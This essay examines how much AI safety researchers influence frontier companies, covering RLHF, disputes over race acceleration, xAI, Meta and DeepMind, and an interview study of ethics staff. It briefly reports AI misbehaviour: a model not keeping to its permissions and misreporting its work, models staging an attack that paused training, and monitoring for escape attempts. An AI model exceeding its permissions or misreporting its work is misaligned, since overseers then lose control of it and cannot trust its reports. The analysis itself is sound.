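If both clips have the same score, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the person will choose A. If A scores one point higher, the prediction is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. Meanwhile, the AI system learns by reinforcement to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. People had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

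Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they were following an approach other researchers had published in 2012 and 2014. They described their own contribution as making it work for much more complex tasks. Someone else could have taken that step, but in five years nobody had taught a machine anything so complicated from human feedback.

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, its main language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language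 model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

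The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. An executive could accept that argument without caring about catastrophic risk.

InstructGPT also usually did what a user asked, even if the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers warned that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse.

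### Did RLHF speed up the race?

OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people in the AI safety community concluded that researchers trying to make AI safer had instead given the world less time to prepare for dangerous AI.

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and commenters argued about the essay at length. One guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The commenter credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

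The dispute was partly about the size of the effect. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2–5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The commenter thought each extra dollar would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of the money would go directly towards that goal. Together, those guesses imply a speed-up of three to ten weeks. Neither side had much evidence for its numbers, but even ten weeks is much less than the years by which people often say RLHF accelerated AI.

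They also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused a similar sensation, because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved and could now easily try one in a chat window. OpenAI sold one model trained mostly by imitation and a later one trained with RLHF, and comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. The later model may also have learned from different text, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

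His critic cited Bing's chatbot, saying its insults and sulking had made it "economically unviable". Its failure would suggest that RLHF was worth a great deal if Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone, but that was an outsider's guess. Microsoft had also launched the chatbot against OpenAI's advice, and the quick launch may explain some of the failure.

The remaining disagreement was about who else would have developed RLHF. In a reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said he believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would obviously have done "this or something else equally good". The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety. The only other company with a comparable RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The argument that someone else would have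 developed RLHF is weaker if that person was also a safety researcher.

Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, objects more broadly in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that companies find good ideas quickly only when many competent people are competing to find them. It argues that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and they were under little commercial pressure. Conjecture accepts that something like RLHF might have come eventually.

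If RLHF was about to arrive anyway, its inventors did little harm but also deserve little credit for the better behaviour of today's models. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters. He wanted researchers to have a working version early so they could study its failures, including cases where people can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. The Superalignment team later studied that problem in its weak-to-strong experiments.

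Safety researchers probably influenced when companies got RLHF and what the first version looked like more than whether companies would ever use it. After GPT-3, any company with a language model to sell had a strong reason to find a cheap way to make it follow instructions. RLHF's adoption is therefore limited evidence about researchers' influence on safeguards that don't improve a product.

### xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

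Another way to look for safety researchers' influence is to compare companies with stronger and weaker safety teams. If its former employees are right, xAI may be the closest to a frontier company without safety staff. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. By then six of the twelve founders had gone. Ba thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team, so his departure alone is not evidence of a dispute.

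Two former xAI employees were more critical when they spoke to The Verge, a technology news site, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said that many staff had become disillusioned with the sexual content produced by Grok, xAI's chatbot, and with its lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk described some of the departures as part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". He answered the criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety", according to *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a report on the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

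Musk's answer has some merit, because a separate safety team can encourage everyone else to leave the problem to it. OpenAI's Mark Chen gave a similar reason for bringing safety and research together, but he kept people whose main job was to test models. If nobody has that job, engineers must find time for testing while they are trying to finish a launch.

Devin Kim, an engineer who says he tried to raise such problems, is suing xAI. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about how little priority safety was getting. His lawsuit alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on safety to the company's leaders. These are still only Kim's allegations, but if a court finds that he is right, xAI's leaders missed a warning because someone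 removed the person who was about to deliver it.

Google DeepMind has a much stronger tradition of safety research, which includes helping to invent RLHF and later work on interpretability. Its leaders sought legal independence from Google but failed to get it. Independence might have let them refuse Google's requests to launch a model, though it would not have given DeepMind's safety researchers a veto over their own executives. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety report. Having good researchers evidently did not ensure that the public got the test results on time, though the delay doesn't show that the testing itself was late or poor.

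Less is public about the standing of safety staff at Meta. Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence to conclude that Google had a properly supported trust and safety team, but not enough to conclude that Meta did. Yet Stelling and colleagues graded Meta's safety framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, so DeepMind's long tradition of safety research made almost no difference on that measure.

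Meta's most important release decision has been to let anyone download the weights of many of its models. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the company can't withdraw a model if someone discovers a danger. Ouyang and colleagues noted this difficulty in 2022, but they also noted that keeping models closed shuts most people out of the technology. Whether to publish weights is a question of business strategy as well as safety, so a safety team may have little say in the decision even if it tests the model thoroughly.

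#### Why these differences prove little

If xAI is less careful than Google DeepMind, its weaker safety team may be a result of its carelessness rather than the cause. An owner who sees safeguards as censorship will hire fewer people to build them, and those people will be more likely to leave. A cautious founder may hire many safety researchers and release models carefully, even if the researchers never change his mind.

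Companies differ in other ways too. Google is an enormous business with much to lose from an investigation. A company trying to catch up has more reason to skip tests than one that is ahead. A company that sells an unrestricted chatbot weakens its selling point whenever it adds a restriction.

Comparisons can also make safety researchers look less influential than they are. A company that employs none can use methods that others have published, as many developers have done with RLHF. Researchers also move between companies, so Anthropic's practices partly reflect what people learned at OpenAI.

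Changes within one company are more informative. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, seven months before Ba left, so his departure can't explain the omission. A cleaner test would be a company that lost its safety team for an unrelated reason, such as a family illness or a visa problem, while its owner, products and competitors stayed the same. If its testing then got worse, losing the team was probably the cause. No such case is known at a frontier company.

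### What ethics staff at technology companies can change

Researchers can also ask people who do this work what happens when they find a problem. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. They included engineers, product managers and researchers, half from social media companies and half from companies that mainly sold to other businesses. The interviews took place between February and July 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. The paper groups the answers into recurring themes.

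The staff had far more control over measuring harm than over reducing it. One employee had got a fairness measure built into their company's system for testing product changes, but said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures was brought in three months before an important launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

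Ahlawat and colleagues explain this mainly by the fact that product teams decided what to launch. Those teams worked towards goals a few weeks or months away. Ethics staff could rarely show how much money a safeguard would save, because a harm that never happens leaves no evidence. In one dispute over a generative AI product, ethics staff wanted to restrict some sensitive requests. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but adopted the more cautious advice for other parts of the system.

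Ethics staff had most success with three kinds of argument:

- **The law.** One participant said that a lawyer who calls something a legal requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".
- **Product quality.** Businesses and consumers avoid a chatbot that invents facts or insults them, so staff could present safety work as a way to improve sales.
- **A crisis.** During elections, public unrest or bad press, companies gave ethics staff more control than usual, and some emergency fixes grew into lasting projects.

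They had little hope for other problems. A product manager said that if fairness work carried no legal risk and clearly harmed the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". The paper's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can sell.

#### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

The three arguments fit much of what has happened at frontier companies. RLHF improved the companies' products. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after an attack by its own models, and California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel that no company had to provide before. The rush to test GPT-4o resembles what several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described.

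But the study deliberately left out legal and policy staff, as well as researchers who had no contact with product teams, so it provides little evidence about people who influence a company by inventing a training method or writing its scaling policy. The interviews also ended two months before Anthropic published the first such policy. A tester at a company with a capability threshold can point to a written rule, which most participants could not do.

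It may be even harder to make the case for work on catastrophic risk than for work on fairness. A fairness team can count how often a system treats one group worse than another, while a team worried about a model escaping human control may have only simulated examples. But the founders of some frontier companies say they started them because of catastrophic risk, so executives there may be more sympathetic to safety staff.

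The study also relies on participants' descriptions of their own influence, and nobody asked the product teams for their side. The interviews are evidence of how ethics staff win or lose, but a sample of 26 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, can't show how common each experience is.

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are the clearest exception to the pattern. The company added these expensive protections as a precaution, without a crisis or any known legal requirement. Anthropic may have hoped to gain from a reputation for caution, but its written policy is a more direct explanation, and safety staff helped produce the evidence that the policy depended on. Of the decisions the companies have explained, this is one of the least likely to have happened without safety staff.

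### Is it better to work inside?

People worried about AI disagree about whether to take safety jobs at the companies building it. Supporters argue that insiders have access nobody else can get, bring expertise executives lack, and can influence decisions when it matters. Opponents argue that insiders make a company look more responsible than it is, help it build more powerful models, and gradually accept what they once objected to.

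#### Access, expertise and influence

Access is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. Anthropic's researchers could audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 the way they did before its release because they had access to its internal computations. Altman promised outsiders employee-like access, but OpenAI's assessors still had to work with approved lists of staff. Some research doesn't need such access, though. Cammarata used an open model to challenge a central theory of interpretability.

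Expertise helped OpenAI recognise that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its permissions or report its work accurately. Executives might have noticed later from customers' complaints, but only after the model was in use. But having skilled people inside is not enough. The OpenAI staff who let the cybersecurity evaluation continue before the Hugging Face attack had access and relevant knowledge.

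The evidence on safety researchers' influence at critical moments is mixed. A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team arranged the fallback plan for GPT-4o, which an outsider could not have done. The researcher may have succeeded because managers could grant the request without missing their launch date. Sutskever, by contrast, had a vote on OpenAI's board but lost his influence after voting against Altman.

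#### Credibility, capabilities and accommodation

Safety researchers can lend a company credibility even if they intend the opposite. Sutskever and Leike's reputations made OpenAI's promise of compute easier to believe, and Anthropic employees did the same for their company's pledge to pause. In both cases, outsiders would have been better informed if they had trusted the researchers less. But the researchers also made the promises specific enough for others to notice when a company fell short. Leike's resignation did more to expose OpenAI's shortfall than any outside critic had.

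RLHF is the main example, though not the only one, of safety work that made AI more capable, or at least more useful. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted larger language models partly so that people could give them meaningful feedback about human values. He then argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back release, to gain time for safety work. GPT-3 was one reason researchers at other companies decided to build large models of their own, so he lost some of the time he hoped to gain.

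This objection applies much less to other safety jobs. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a weapon, or who monitors agents for attempts to escape, does little to make the next model more powerful. The work may still help the company sell a model by reassuring customers and regulators.

Gradual accommodation is hard to measure because people rarely notice it in themselves, but Ahlawat and colleagues found signs of it. Some participants narrowed their requests because they expected product teams to refuse, and several thought it right that product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought his or her job was to inform them. These people may simply have understood how companies work, but narrowing requests in advance also leaves product teams with less to overrule.

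At Anthropic, Karnofsky may have changed his mind about firm commitments to fit the company's views, or because he learned that they didn't work. But his colleagues Hubinger and Marks have publicly warned about the danger, so working there has not made them complacent about it. It may still have made them more willing to help build the technology despite the danger.

In September 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic instead of taking a safety job there, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board committee on safety. Both thought the industry was on a dangerous course. They may disagree less than their choices suggest, because Christiano's committee has formal powers that Coxon would not have had in a staff job.
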